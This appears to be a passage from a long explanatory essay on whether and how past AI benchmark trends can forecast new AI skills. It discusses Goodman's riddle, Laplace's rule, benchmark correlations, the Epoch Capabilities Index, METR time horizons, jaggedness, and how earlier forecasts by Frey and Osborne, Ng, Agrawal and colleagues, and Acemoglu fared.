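Everything that happened up to 2026 has the same probability under both rules. In Bayesian terms, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other. Here that ratio is 1, so the record doesn't change the odds, and anyone who finds "gains continue" more believable must have some other reason.

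Dickens's reason is that continued gains are "the simplest extrapolation". The other rule looks contrived because it mentions a date, but Goodman showed that whether a rule has to mention a date depends on vocabulary. A second invented word, "bleen", describes things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise", and would think green was the contrived colour.

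A sceptic about AI can argue similarly from the ordinary concept of a maturing technology. Airliners gained speed quickly until the 1960s, and since then they have become safer and more economical without getting any faster. Someone who thinks of AI as this kind of technology would expect it to stop gaining new skills, and would think that endless gains needed explaining.

Goodman's own solution was to prefer "entrenched" terms, meaning those that people have often used to make successful predictions. "Green" has a long history of such use, while "grue" has none. Entrenchment gives us a reason to reject a rule that arbitrarily picks out the end of 2026, but it helps less against the sceptic, because people have often successfully predicted both steady growth and levelling off.

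Causes are a better guide. Emeralds are green because of traces of elements such as chromium, which don't depend on when someone first looks at the stone. AI's gains depend on computing power, data and training methods, and none of these is due to change just because 2026 ends. The third premise therefore relies on the second, because "gains continue" is the better projection as long as the causes of the gains do.

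A forecaster who says that gains will stop now must also explain why now. The same forecast would have had equally good support from the record in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, and would have been wrong each time. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough probability that gains will continue. If something has happened in each of the past *n* years, and the forecaster began with no idea how likely it was, the chance that it happens next year is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Five years of gains give 6/7, or about 86%. The rule treats all years as interchangeable, so a known reason for next year to be different would override it.

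The best argument for fixed skills is that gains will stop where automatic checks can no longer reward them, or where training data runs short, as it may for physical work. Neither limit depends on a date, so Goodman's riddle does not count against this argument.

One reply is that people have named a final boundary before and been wrong. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne wrote that a computer's ability to do a task depended on a programmer's ability to write down the rules for it, and Erdil notes that deep learning overturned this within a decade. The other reply is that models have also improved at some work that a computer can't easily check. In TasteVal, they got better at choosing experiments even though developers may not have trained them for it. Neither reply shows that models will cross the suspected boundary, so a careful version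 of the third premise would be only that nobody has established a final boundary.

### Ten unlikely skills

If the premises hold, AI will probably gain some new skill, but any particular skill may still be unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten candidates, including planning a company's strategy and rewiring a house, and that each has a 15% chance of arriving in the coming year. A forecaster who considers them one at a time will judge each unlikely, even if AI will probably gain at least one of them.

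If each of the ten skills has a 15% chance of arriving and the skills are independent, the chance that none arrives is 0.85^10, or about 20%, so the chance of at least one is about 80%. Doubting each skill individually therefore doesn't justify concluding that AI will gain none of them.

The chance of gaining at least one skill depends heavily on whether the skills are independent. If all ten depend on the same breakthrough, they arrive together or not at all, and the chance of at least one is only 15%. Most realistic cases lie between full independence and complete dependence on one breakthrough. Each skill has a 15% chance overall in every row of the table.

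| How the ten skills are linked | Chance of at least one | Average number gained |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 1.5 |
| In half of years each has a 25% chance, in the other half 5% | 67% | 1.5 |
| In one year in five each has a 75% chance, in other years none | 20% | 1.5 |
| All arrive together or none does | 15% | 1.5 |

The average number of skills gained is the same in all four cases. Links between the skills make it more likely that a year brings no new skills, but they also increase the average number gained in the years that do. Someone who defends the fixed-skills forecast by saying that new skills depend on a shared breakthrough has to accept that, if the breakthrough comes, AI will gain many skills at once.

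Progress on the ten skills may be partly linked and partly independent. Better pretraining and faster research could help with all ten. But a robot that rewires houses also needs hardware and experience of physical work, which don't help much with planning strategy.

The fixed-skills forecast also allows for a few new skills, which makes it harder to refute in a single year. If the ten skills are independent, the chance that AI gains at most one of them in a year is 54%. If the yearly chance stays at 15%, each skill has a 39% chance of arriving within three years. Over that period, the chance that AI gains at least one is above 99%, and the chance that it gains at most one falls to 6%. If the skills arrive only together, the chance that AI gains any of them in three years is 39%.

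The calculation also limits what Dickens can claim. The statement that AI will soon learn to do "the things it's currently bad at" sounds like a prediction about all or most of them. If ten skills each have an independent 15% chance of being gained within a year, the chance of gaining all ten in that year is less than one in 100 million. Even if the skills always arrive together, the chance is only 15%.

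Dickens is pessimistic about multi-year projects that leave part of the work to people because AI is bad at it. If that part is a single task, a 39% chance that AI learns it within three years may be an acceptable risk. But if the plan fails as soon as AI learns any one of ten tasks, each with that chance independently of the others, failure is almost certain.

### Three views of what a trend can reveal

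Erdil agrees that AI will gain new skills but doubts that extrapolation predicts them well. He thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for predicting the rate of progress on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks that AI can't do, or does very poorly, he would start by judging the task's difficulty from how much data exists for it, how many resources it takes to reward success, and what the human brain needs in order to do it.

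His main reason is that a score near zero is of very little use for predicting later scores, which rarely move in straight lines. If a model goes from 1% to 2% on a benchmark in a year, a straight line reaches 100% after another 98 years, but the best SWE-bench scores went from about 2% to about 81% in roughly two years.

Erdil also thinks that forecasters who extrapolate tend to picture future AI as present AI with improvements. His example is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. In Erdil's rough reconstruction, language models could affect 20% of tasks, and automation would be worth the cost for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Costs on these tasks would fall by about 15%, a productivity gain of 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives 0.8%.

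Erdil finds this reasonable for a technology that amounts to "LLMs, but better" (LLMs are large language models). But for the first number, Acemoglu assumes that the range of tasks stays fixed for ten years. If that number doubled to 40% and nothing else changed, the estimate would double too. Acemoglu's calculation therefore relies on a zeroth-order forecast of AI's range of skills, the procedure Dickens objects to.

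Erdil and Dickens disagree less than they seem to, because Erdil extrapolates too. He expects AI's abilities to change as much in the next decade as they did between 2016 and 2025, which extends a trend in the range of AI's skills rather than in its scores. He needs a different kind of reasoning to predict which tasks AI will be able to do next and how soon.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are more sceptical. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the book's website, accepts that a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. But developers have to build the model to find out what a given height on the line means in practice. Perplexity, another measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls predictably, but nobody could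 have said in advance how well a model with a given perplexity would play chess.

Kaplan's comparison of models supports this point. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but oaoage lists their AECI scores as 130, 133 and 140. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, with a loss of about 0.876 against 0.902, so a forecaster ranking the two by loss would have put GPT-4.5 ahead, yet it scored 137 and o3 scored 149. Pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning.

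Loss is still some guide to ability. Kaplan writes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In the 2024 experiments on partly trained models, MMLU scores began to rise once loss fell below a certain level. But the researchers found that level by testing the models, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Their objection also applies to the fixed-skills forecast, because if nobody knows what further drops in loss will bring, nobody can rule out new skills.

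Karnofsky is more hopeful about trends. He argues that a steady change in one quantity can reveal a future that looks nothing like the present. Water heated from 70°F to 150°F doesn't bubble, but someone who knows that it boils at 212°F can predict that it will if the heating continues. People could similarly foresee a global emergency from the early growth in coronavirus cases. Karnofsky hoped to forecast powerful AI in the same way, from underlying trends such as the size and cost of models.

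Yudkowsky and Soares's objection applies to skills that no machine has ever had, because there is no earlier case to learn from. By contrast, people know the boiling point of water because they have boiled it before, and they knew from earlier epidemics that enough infections will fill the hospitals. Karnofsky recognised part of this problem. He thought experts would fiercely dispute any vertical axis for how "impressive" AI is, and he noted that computers became superhuman at chess long before they could reliably tell pictures of dogs from pictures of cats.

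Karnofsky also considered the possibility that AI would first master whatever a person can do in one second, then in ten seconds, and so on, but he warned that even this could be a confusing basis for a forecast. METR has since built a similar scale, the time horizon. Its tasks come mostly from software, so a horizon of 16 hours is weak evidence of whether AI can do two minutes of an electrician's work.

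## Whether progress on measured tasks tells us about other tasks

Progress in programming is evidence of progress in an electrician's work, even if nobody has tested AI on wiring, if AI's abilities rise together, but hardly so if developers have to work on each ability separately. Researchers have tried to find out which is true by comparing models' scores on different benchmarks.

### How closely benchmarks agree

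Epoch AI compares benchmarks using the Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the models and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* models the formula is 1 − 6*S*/(*n*³ − *n*), where *S* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here is an invented example with five models.

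| Model | Rank in mathematics | Rank in coding | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. Eight of the ten pairs of models come in the same order on both benchmarks.

Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Its notes on method give 15 benchmarks and swap the last two figures, apparently by mistake.) A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

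Much of this agreement may come from scores rising over time. Suppose developers raise two unrelated skills by 10 points a year each. Each model scores about 5 points above or below the trend on each skill, and a model that is above the trend on one skill is no more likely to be above it on the other. The correlation between the two scores is then higher when the models cover a longer period.

| Period over which the models came out | Correlation between the two skills |
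|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.25 |
| 2 years | 0.57 |
| 3 years | 0.75 |
| 6 years | 0.92 |

Over three years, two skills that shared only steady investment would show about the same correlation that Epoch AI found, and Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. A benchmark that includes only models released since December 2024 is more likely to rank them differently from other benchmarks.

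### One large component and one small one

Correlations compare benchmarks two at a time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal-component analysis, a standard method for summarising a large table with a few numbers, to see whether a single quantity underlies the scores on all the benchmarks.

The table had a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Epoch AI kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled each gap with an estimate based on the five most similar cases. The analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, called the first component. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until no variation is left. Epoch AI also ran the same analysis on a table of random numbers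 of the same shape, to see how large a component can get by chance.

The first component captured about half of all the variation. If the 20 benchmarks were unrelated, a component would capture 5% on average. Every benchmark that Epoch AI lists for this component has a similar positive weight, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. A model that scores high on the component therefore tends to do well on all the listed benchmarks, which is why Epoch AI calls it general capability.

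The next component was barely larger than chance would produce. It gives positive weights to office tasks, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights to video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI. The remaining components looked like noise.

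Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce a large first component. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and raising it improves them at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, which all rise because customers want them and developers pay to improve them. AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, came from something like the contingent world. Early language models looked more like products of the deep world, because training on ordinary web text let them beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

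Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but an untested skill would improve without anyone working on it in the deep world, and only if developers made the effort in the contingent world. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though not conclusive, because that data might also improve other skills. Even in the contingent world, Epoch AI expects broad improvement to continue as long as investment does.

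In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) compared these results with research on human intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single component typically captures 40–60% of the variation in scores. Krakauer found that the comparable figure for 19 language models on five benchmarks was 90%. Psychologists have disagreed for a century about what such a component means. One theory, from 1916, is that each test draws on many small abilities, and that scores correlate because the tests share some of them. On this theory, such a component can appear even if nobody has a general ability.

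The general factor in AI may have become weaker. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It captured 64% among four models released from September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change.

According to the *ADELE technical blog*, other studies have found different numbers of factors: one found a single general factor, and another found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). The blog attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in which models researchers test and to benchmark collections that cover too little of what minds can do. If the number of factors depends on the choice of benchmarks, a factor found with today's benchmarks may not extend to tasks they don't cover.

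### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI turned the general factor into a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which can compare models that never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

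A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve, and it is steep when all its questions are about equally hard.

Suppose an old model scores 27% on an easy benchmark with a slope of 1, and a newer model scores 88%. The formula puts the old model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and the newer model two units above it, so they are three units apart. On a harder benchmark with the same slope, the newer model scores 27% and the latest model 50%, which puts them one unit apart. The latest model is therefore four units above the old one, although the two have never been tested on the same benchmark.

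Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit 1,324 real scores. Those scores covered about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI later rescaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale is arbitrary, but a gain of 10 points is supposed to be equally impressive anywhere on it.

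The index predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. It also accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), more than most single benchmarks did. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, as do many of the index's benchmarks. The METR result shows that the index can predict how models will do on another test of familiar work.

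Some of its errors also follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully capture what a model can do, and that they chose one for simplicity.

### METR's comparison of different fields

A general factor could exist even if AI were years further ahead in some fields than in others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) measured those gaps by estimating time horizons from nine existing benchmarks.

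METR ran almost no new tests. It used published scores and estimates of how long each task takes a person to estimate the horizon that best fit the scores. It assumed that a model's odds of failure rise by a constant factor each time the length of a task doubles. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to calculate that factor, so for those METR used its average from the original software tasks, about 1.8. With that factor, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

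| Field | Time horizon in early 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |

METR's original software trend was therefore not an outlier. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any of the fields METR examined. METR thought that even fields where AI could replace people for only seconds or minutes might reach horizons of days or weeks within five years.

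In computer use, a model has to operate programs and websites made for people. A horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind, or about two years if doubling takes four months. Part of the gap may have come from a narrow weakness, since OSWorld, which introduced one benchmark, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure without seeing the screen.

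Computer use has since improved a lot. In *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, Kirgis (2026) wrote in March that models could now more or less use a computer, which they couldn't before, and that benchmark progress had roughly doubled in six months. They were still so slow that Kirgis would rather have done the tasks without them. METR's trend would have turned a two-minute horizon in March 2025 into about 16 minutes a year later. Kirgis's account fits that but doesn't measure the horizon. A skill far behind the others kept improving until it became useful, as the new-skills forecast would predict.

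Self-driving shows that AI doesn't improve at the same speed in every field. At 0.6 doublings a year, self-driving performance improves eightfold in five years, while a horizon that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold. Scores in the two fields would be highly correlated because both are improving, but the gap between them widens every year.

METR also found tasks for which a time horizon makes little sense. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but only because a longer video doesn't make a question much harder. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's pay didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. So a forecaster can't assume that work is hard for AI because it takes people a long time or is expensive.

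METR's data were rough because it often had to estimate how long people take to do the tasks, and for one set of mathematics problems a researcher timed himself. More seriously, only computer use had short horizons, so METR couldn't tell whether fields that lag far behind usually catch up or stagnate. The benchmarks also leave out most of the skills required in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

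### What gets measured

Benchmarks are not a random sample of work. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes it easy to improve models on them through reinforcement learning. It adds that designers may choose fields where they expect progress soon, since a test that every model fails for years is of little use. Either bias would make AI's progress look broader and faster than it is.

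Suppose researchers measure 10 skills that improve by 20 points a year and don't measure 40 others that improve by 5. Someone who looks only at benchmarks will conclude that AI improves by 20 points a year, when the average for all 50 skills is 8. Correlations between measured and unmeasured skills won't reveal the mistake. If successive models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a programming test and would score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on rewiring a house, the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated even though none of the models can rewire a house.

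In an online debate in 2025, a programmer argued that this bias is built into the way developers work. Developers can improve what they can score, because they find out quickly whether a change helped. Training on one kind of exam may also improve a model's performance on other exams, but not on the rest of an expert's job. On PhD-level science questions, for example, models went from slightly better than guessing to better than experts in about 18 months, but in the programmer's view they had not become correspondingly better research assistants. They lacked "taste", the sense of what matters in a messy situation, and the ability to work without supervision. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could beat the programmer in a coding contest but couldn't do the programmer's job for even an hour.

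The programmer expected these gaps to close slowly and thought developers might not seriously try to close them until 2027 or 2028. Both gaps have since narrowed faster than expected. TasteVal found large gains in one form of taste, choosing AI experiments, though models still lagged behind the strongest experts at checking whether a result was real.

Models can also complete much longer software tasks without supervision, but they are still not dependable colleagues. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu's account of heavy use since late 2025, reports that agents do things that would get a person fired immediately. Luu responds by running a thousand more of them. That makes sense if the work is cheap and someone or something catches the mistakes, so agents can be very useful without the skill the programmer described.

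These examples count against the claim that hard-to-measure abilities barely improve, but they don't remove the bias. Researchers learned how much taste had improved only by inventing a test for it, in a field where they could score the results of experiments. There is no comparable test of taste in running a hospital ward. The argument is also hard to refute in general, because any ability that somebody measures is no longer an unmeasured one. But the programmer named two missing abilities in advance, and models improved at both.

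Benchmark designers could reduce the bias by testing work that is harder to grade. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* recommends this because useful tasks often have no short answer that is simply right or wrong. Such tests cost more, and graders may disagree.

### Jagged profiles

Abilities that go together in people don't always go together in AI. Someone who can answer PhD-level science questions can almost certainly count how many times two lines cross. But Helen Toner pointed out in her October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, that models that got about half of such science questions right in 2024 struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice.

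An AI system has a jagged profile if it is expert at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. The method expresses a model's score on each task as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average, and limits very large values so that one superhuman result can't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of those numbers. It is 0 for a model that is equally far above or below the human average on every task.

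The worked example uses a 15-question mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles. People average 6.24 on the contest, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and 64.2% on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Mathematics, relative to people | Puzzles, relative to people | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 41% | +1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
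| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 75% | +2.29 | +0.47 | 0.91 |

The two benchmarks rank the models the same way. But Gemini 2.5 Pro could not match an average person on the puzzles, despite its mathematics score. The next version could, and its performance was more even across tasks.

Part of that smoothing was inevitable, because a perfect score in mathematics is only 2.5 standard deviations above the human average. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore had little room to improve there and a lot of room on the puzzles. The human averages also come from different groups, and people who enter a mathematics contest are much better at mathematics than the public. Morris and colleagues offer the calculation as an illustration of their method, and two tasks can't show whether AI in general is becoming less jagged.

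Toner, who works at a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expects jaggedness to last. Some work, such as business strategy, is hard to check, and some depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Toner describes a colleague who manages the centre's finances, which involves awkward software, out-of-date instructions and knowing whom to ask for an exception. An AI system could read every document and still lack the colleague's knowledge. Other work is risky to give to an AI system because somebody will try to trick the system, and physical work needs more than a computer.

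AI performance can be uneven within a single job, as Anthropic's experiment with a small office shop showed. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, which would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier. It also passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't checked what they cost. A benchmark for any one of these tasks would have been a poor predictor of whether Claude could run the shop.

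Toner doesn't conclude that AI will stop gaining skills. AI could stay jagged and still eventually surpass people at most or all things, and it could cause great disruption before then. The jaggedness mainly affects the order in which skills arrive and how long people have to adjust between them.

### Scores that rank models without measuring them

Even where AI's abilities rise together, it is hard to say by how much. Lewis argues that AI capability has no proper scale, but accepts that benchmarks can rank models. A higher score on a mathematics test is evidence of greater mathematical ability. But a score of 6 out of 10 doesn't mean 50% more ability than a score of 4, and adding up more tests doesn't solve the problem.

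The Epoch Capabilities Index uses an S-shaped formula that determines the spacing between models. When the slope is 1, a rise in score from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other S-shaped curves fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because the overall picture would change little.

A larger problem is that designers create new benchmarks with current models in mind. If AI progress were slowing down, but each new benchmark separated models over a narrower range of ability, the index could still rise in a straight line. Researchers using this method can distinguish these two changes only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same curve. The time horizon depends on tasks chosen in a similar way. Lewis therefore suggests that the apparent speed-up in both measures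 in 2024 may reflect a shared error, in which case neither measure confirms the other.

The choice of scale also affects how large an advance looks. METR's time-horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were about 5 and 12 hours. If each additional hour represents the same amount of capability, that step was larger than all the progress before it. On a logarithmic scale, it was little more than one doubling. Neither scale shows whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do a kind of work that its predecessor couldn't.

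### What a ranking says about an untested skill

The index's formula shows what a forecaster can infer about a task that nobody has tried on AI. Ho and colleagues estimated GPT-5's capability at 2.65 and o3's at 2.51, on the index's original scale. The forecaster doesn't know the task's difficulty or slope, so the table covers three possible difficulties, assuming a slope of 3.

| Difficulty of the untested task | o3's expected score | GPT-5's expected score |
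|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 88% |
| 3 | 19% | 26% |
| 4 | 1% | 2% |

GPT-5 comes out ahead every time, so if the task draws on the general factor at all, the forecaster can reasonably bet on which model is better. Whether either model can do the task well depends entirely on the task's difficulty, which no number of scores on other benchmarks will reveal. If the task also depends on something the index doesn't capture, such as fine motor control, even the ranking could be wrong.

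Testing a few models on the task would supply the missing number, unless they all fail. Scores near zero lie on the flat part of the curve, where tasks of very different difficulty get similar scores. Ho and colleagues think their index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, since few models have yet done well on them. If every model scores 1% on a new task, a forecaster can't tell from those scores whether the skill is one generation of models away or ten.

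## How earlier forecasts of AI's abilities fared

Forecasters have made predictions about the skills AI lacks since the 1950s, and many of those predictions are now old enough to check. Some forecasters assumed the limits of the AI of their day would last, while others promised abilities that arrived decades late or still haven't arrived. Since 2021, researchers have also run contests in which people assign probabilities to AI's future test scores.

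### Three bottlenecks

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated which American jobs computers could take over. Erdil treats the paper as a typical failed extrapolation because it tied what computers could do to a programmer's ability to write down rules. But the paper also described how the limits of automation had recently shifted. In 2003 the economist David Autor and colleagues had given driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as examples of work that nobody could specify in code. Ten years later, Frey and Osborne thought engineers understood both problems well enough to automate many related tasks, because data could now replace many hand-written rules.

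"The Future of Employment" (Frey and Osborne, 2013) concluded that computers could already learn almost any task, given enough data, unless it ran into one of three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation (such as handling irregular objects in a cluttered home), creative intelligence, and social intelligence. The paper predicted that computers probably would not take over work that depended heavily on any of these in the next decade or two.

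Thirteen years later, the physical bottleneck has held up best and the creative one worst, and the paper's reasoning helps explain why. Frey and Osborne thought that a computer could produce something new fairly easily, and that the main obstacle was stating human creative values clearly enough to put them in a program. Developers of language models never had to state those values, because the models learned a great deal about them from examples of human writing, and more from people's ratings of their answers.

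The paper also suggested that large databases of code might eventually allow algorithms to learn one of the most important new skills, writing programs from a person's specification, and to do it better than people. Yet its estimates put software engineers at low risk, along with journalists and scientists, as Frey and Osborne recalled in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* in 2023. The estimates were based on how much each job involved the bottlenecks, and they could not account for AI overcoming one.

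In their 2023 article, Frey and Osborne asked whether they had underestimated automation. They acknowledged how much language models could do, but suggested that such models might already be near their upper limit. They doubted that training sets could grow by orders of magnitude, because developers had already used so much text. They also doubted that companies would keep paying for much larger training runs, since GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million and the business case was unproven.

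This second forecast did badly within two years. By late 2025, models could fix most of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, and AI had reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Developers did spend far more on computing, but they also got large gains from reinforcement learning and better algorithms, which an argument about the supply of text leaves out.

Both forecasts came with a condition. Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets say Oxford experts* quotes Frey as expecting the 2013 bottlenecks to continue "in the absence of major breakthroughs". The condition is reasonable, but it makes the forecast almost impossible to refute, because anyone can call a new skill a breakthrough. A reader planning a career would need to know how likely Frey thought a breakthrough was.

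### The one-second rule

Ng (2016) told business executives in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* that nearly all recent progress had come from one kind of system, which takes an input A and quickly produces a simple response B. For example, a photo tagger takes a picture and indicates whether there are people in it. The article's table covered systems of this kind, so it did not include writing a program or answering questions about a long text.

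This was a fair description of AI in 2016. But Ng also reported that each system needed a huge number of labelled examples, with up to hundreds of thousands of pictures for a photo tagger and tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio for speech recognition. If that had remained true, AI would have gained skills one expensive dataset at a time. Pretraining on ordinary text removed much of the need for labels. By 2020, GPT-3 could attempt tasks it hadn't been specially trained for, given a few examples in its prompt.

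Ng's forecast was a rule of thumb that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it then or soon after. The rule didn't cover longer tasks, and Ng allowed that a breakthrough might make higher levels of intelligence possible, though he saw no clear path to one. An executive who took the rule as a limit on AI's abilities would have been badly mistaken, because METR's time horizon for software had reached several hours by the end of 2025.

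The rule also had exceptions among short tasks. For example, telling whether two lines cross once or twice was still hard for leading models in 2024. A developer could probably have trained a separate system for that task, which is the kind of AI Ng had in mind, so the example doesn't refute him. But it shows that a rule about one kind of AI can mislead when developers switch to another.

### AI as a prediction machine

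In Harvard Business Review (2016), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb described machine intelligence as in essence "a prediction technology", where prediction means using the data one has to fill in information one lacks. They expected AI to make prediction cheap, and people to start using it for work that nobody had thought of as prediction. They compared this to how photography came to rely on arithmetic instead of chemistry once computer chips made calculation cheap.

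The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expected human judgement to become more valuable as AI got better at prediction. In their example of a visit to the doctor, AI predicts what each treatment would do, and the doctor weighs those outcomes for a patient of a particular age and attitude to risk. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they wrote that machine learning was an advance only in "one particular aspect of intelligence: prediction", rather than towards machines that could replace all human thinking.

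Erdil counts this as another failure because systems that write and draw soon overtook the ones the economists described. The economists could answer that a language model does predict, one token at a time. Their 2019 paper treated writing an email as a prediction problem, and reported that Google's suggested replies made up 10% of all Gmail responses within weeks of becoming the default setting in 2018.

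That defence saves the theory, but the theory then no longer rules out any new skill that consists of producing text. If writing an email is prediction, so are programming and planning a company's strategy. The claim that people would keep the work of judgement can still be tested, and AI has made progress on that work. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 chose AI experiments more efficiently than the best human expert. In Harvard Business Review, the economists had partly allowed for this by accepting that some judgement tasks would turn into series of predictions, but they didn't say which ones, as a doctor or a manager would have needed to know.

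### Acemoglu's estimate of 0.7%

Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on the economy has the advantage that anyone can redo it with different assumptions. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which first circulated in 2024, uses a version of Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, a country's productivity gain equals the share of its work that a technology affects multiplied by the average cost saving on that work.

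The share affected comes from two studies. One implies that about 20% of tasks in the United States, weighted by wages, are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or speed them up a great deal. The other concerns computer vision, and its finding, as MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts it, is that about 23% of the tasks AI could ultimately do would be profitable to automate within ten years. Further research suggests savings of about 27% in labour costs. Labour makes up only a little over half of the cost of a task, so the total saving is about 15%. The calculation is then

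0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 = 0.0069, or about 0.7% over ten years.

Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) reports that the April 2024 draft gave 0.71% as the upper limit. Erdil's rough reconstruction was slightly higher because he converted the cost saving into a productivity gain before multiplying.

The table repeats the calculation with other values.

| Tasks exposed to AI | Share of those worth automating | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
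|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% |
| 40% | 23% | 15% | 1.4% |
| 100% | 23% | 15% | 3.5% |
| 40% | 50% | 15% | 3.0% |
| 40% | 50% | 40% | 8.0% |

The estimate is so low partly because it depends on a fixed list of tasks. But even if AI could help with every task in the economy, the estimate's other two numbers would limit the gain to 3.5% over ten years, or about a third of a percentage point a year.

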